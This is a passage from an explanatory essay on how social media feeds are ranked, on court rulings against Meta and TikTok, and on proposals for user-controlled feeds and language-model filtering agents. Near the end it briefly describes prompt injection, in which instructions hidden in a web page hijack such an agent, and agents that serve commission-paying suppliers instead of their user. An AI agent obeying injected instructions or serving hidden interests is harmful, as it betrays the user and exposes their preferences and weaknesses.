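A feed's ranking depends on weights the company chooses, so it is doubtful that the feed simply mirrors the user's interests. When X cut the weight on replies, it could have reordered a user's feed without any change in that user's interests. Choosing the weights gives companies a better argument that a ranking expresses their judgement, but makes it harder for them to claim that they only give users what users want. Still, a company that picks its weights to maximise viewing time may not be trying to express anything, and courts could reasonably treat its ranking differently from a newspaper's choice of front page.

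California's law stops a platform from using a child's behaviour to keep them scrolling, but also from using it to find things they would value. If a parent consents, the restriction no longer applies, and the platform can go back to maximising engagement. The parent can decide whether the child has a personalised feed, but not what the feed optimises for.

Such rules also require platforms to know who is a child. Biedscheid called age verification the key to making Meta's platforms safe for adolescents, but found it hard to require for users near 13, who rarely have identity documents. Federal privacy law restricts the collection of data from younger children, including data that could reveal their age.

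### Settings that users control

Users could also set the objective themselves. People want different things from a feed, and this way no company or legislature would have to choose one objective for everybody. An adult who wanted an exciting feed could have one, which removes most of the objection that the system is paternalistic.

Many controls don't let users change the platform's objective. A "not interested" button gives the platform more evidence about a user's tastes, but the platform still decides what to maximise. To change the objective, users need something like the sliders in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, which set the weights directly.

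The difference may help explain why some controls disappoint people. The Commission found that tapping "not interested" on TikTok stops working after a while, and that refreshing the feed helps only briefly. As an invented example, which may not match TikTok's system, suppose a recommender learns from a user's last 200 interactions and counts one tap as heavily as 20 skipped videos. The tap will have some effect at first, but after 200 more videos it will no longer count. If the user has paused on a few diet videos in the meantime, those may come back. If the user had instead been able to set a weight to zero, it would have stayed at zero.

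The Commission's tests are useful evidence because they examined what TikTok recommended afterwards, not just whether users liked having the button. Martin reports that investigators analysed internal company documents and around 20,000 videos, with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. But because they keep their testing methods secret to stop platforms from gaming them, outsiders can't easily check how quickly the controls stopped working or for how many people.

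Controls also take time to use, and few people use the ones they already have. SCL's *European Commission says TikTok’s addictive design breaches DSA* reports the Commission's findings that users could easily dismiss TikTok's time limits and that its parental controls required time and skill from parents. The New Mexico order partly addresses this by requiring Meta to show new users under 18 a daily information screen for 30 days, which may cover rabbit holes and how to reset the algorithm. Some teenagers will learn how to do the reset, but most people keep the default settings, and Meta still chooses the default objective.

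Choosing a feed takes less effort than adjusting a page of sliders, because someone else has already set the weights. Under a proposal called *middleware*, independent companies would supply these feeds, and users would pick one to rank the posts on an existing platform. A user who distrusted Instagram's objective could keep their friends there and let a different company order their posts. This would close much of the interest gap if the new company had no similar conflict of interest.

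Lazar and colleagues think middleware has largely stalled, despite Bluesky's custom feeds, because platforms don't share their behavioural data, citing competition and data-protection law. Without those data, an independent company might want to serve users but understand them less well than the platform does. Users would then exchange an interest gap for a larger inference gap.

### Agents that filter for the user

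Lazar and colleagues propose using language models to get around this problem. Their agent would keep a written description of the user's preferences and values, which the user could read and correct, and a record of what it had shown them. It would collect items from platforms or the open web, and a language model would rank them using the description and the record. Someone who visits X only for new research on AI could have the agent gather papers from archives, blogs and forums instead. Someone with friends on four networks could see all their friends' news in one place.

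A language model can also improve a platform's own recommender, as in CTRL-Rec, but the platform then decides how much users' requests count. With a separate agent, the platform does not make that decision.

The proposal depends on whether an agent can understand people without watching everything they do. Lazar and colleagues argue that it can, because it can read posts to learn what they are about and ask users what they care about. They cite research in which systems based on written profiles did about as well as matrix factorisation, an older technique. Zielnicki and colleagues estimate that Netflix would lose only 4% of its engagement if it used matrix factorisation. If the loss from using an agent were that small, many people might accept it in return for a feed that served their own goals. However, results for film recommendations may not carry over to social media, and engagement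 may be a poor measure of what users would lose.

Conversation also has the weaknesses of surveys, and when a user asks for documentaries on Sunday but wants gossip on Monday night, the agent will have to decide which preference to follow. At least the user can see and change the description, which they can't do with a platform's hidden list of numbers.

Reading posts also takes a lot of computation. An agent that considers 1,000 fifty-word posts a day has to process 50,000 words for a single user, about the length of a short novel. Lazar and colleagues expect falling computing costs to solve this. They are less sure how to reduce the effort for users, who may prefer a feed that requires none, and say only that designers will have to balance the two.

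Platforms may refuse to cooperate with agents that browse on users' behalf. Lazar (2024), in *Frontier AI Ethics*, calls these agents "Attention Guardians" and expects the major platforms to block them. The agents would work better on social networks with open protocols, which let outside software read posts. That isn't much help to someone whose friends are all on Instagram, unless the law forces Instagram to allow the agent.

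An agent can also serve interests other than its user's. A supplier that earns commission on what the agent recommends has the same kind of conflict of interest as a shop that promotes its own kettles. Lazar and colleagues acknowledge that agents could give technology companies finer control over people's lives, particularly if everyone comes to use one for everything. Outsiders could also take control of an agent through *prompt injection*, by hiding instructions in a web page for it to follow. A hijacked agent would have a detailed description of its user's wishes and weaknesses. An agent that the user pays for and can replace seems much safer than one from an advertising company, but either could be hijacked this way.

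### When other people bear the cost

Serving the user sometimes harms other people. According to the New Mexico ruling, Meta found in internal tests in 2019 that when users followed minors, Instagram recommended similar accounts, and that 26% of the accounts it recommended to "groomers" belonged to teenagers. Arturo Bejar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that the product is very good at connecting people with their interests, whatever those interests are. A better estimate of what groomers wanted would have put more children in danger, and so would an agent that faithfully followed their instructions.

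The court prohibited Meta from ever recommending an account that belongs to someone under 18 to an adult who isn't already connected to them. If the risk to children were only a penalty in the ranking score, a high enough prediction of engagement could outweigh it, but the prohibition applies regardless of predicted engagement. The judge refused to redesign the algorithm but was willing to forbid one of its results, which is easier to define and check.

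Writing such a rule for political content is much harder. Lazar and colleagues point out that people may want a society capable of democratic debate, but nothing they click on expresses that wish. Each person can prefer an angry, one-sided feed while disliking what happens when everyone has one. Critics worry that personal agents would make these feeds more extreme. Lazar and colleagues reply that people can already choose to see only views they agree with, but mostly don't, and that users can ask their agents for variety. However, the users who most need variety may be the least likely to ask for it.

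A government that required variety would have to define it, and would then be influencing which political opinions its citizens read. The free-expression objection is strongest here, even if the ranking itself isn't speech. X avoids some of this difficulty in Community Notes, the corrections that users attach to posts, by ranking notes partly by whether people with different political views approve of them. No official has to decide which notes are good. If a whole feed were ranked this way, somebody would still have to decide how much weight to give that approval relative to what each user wants to see.
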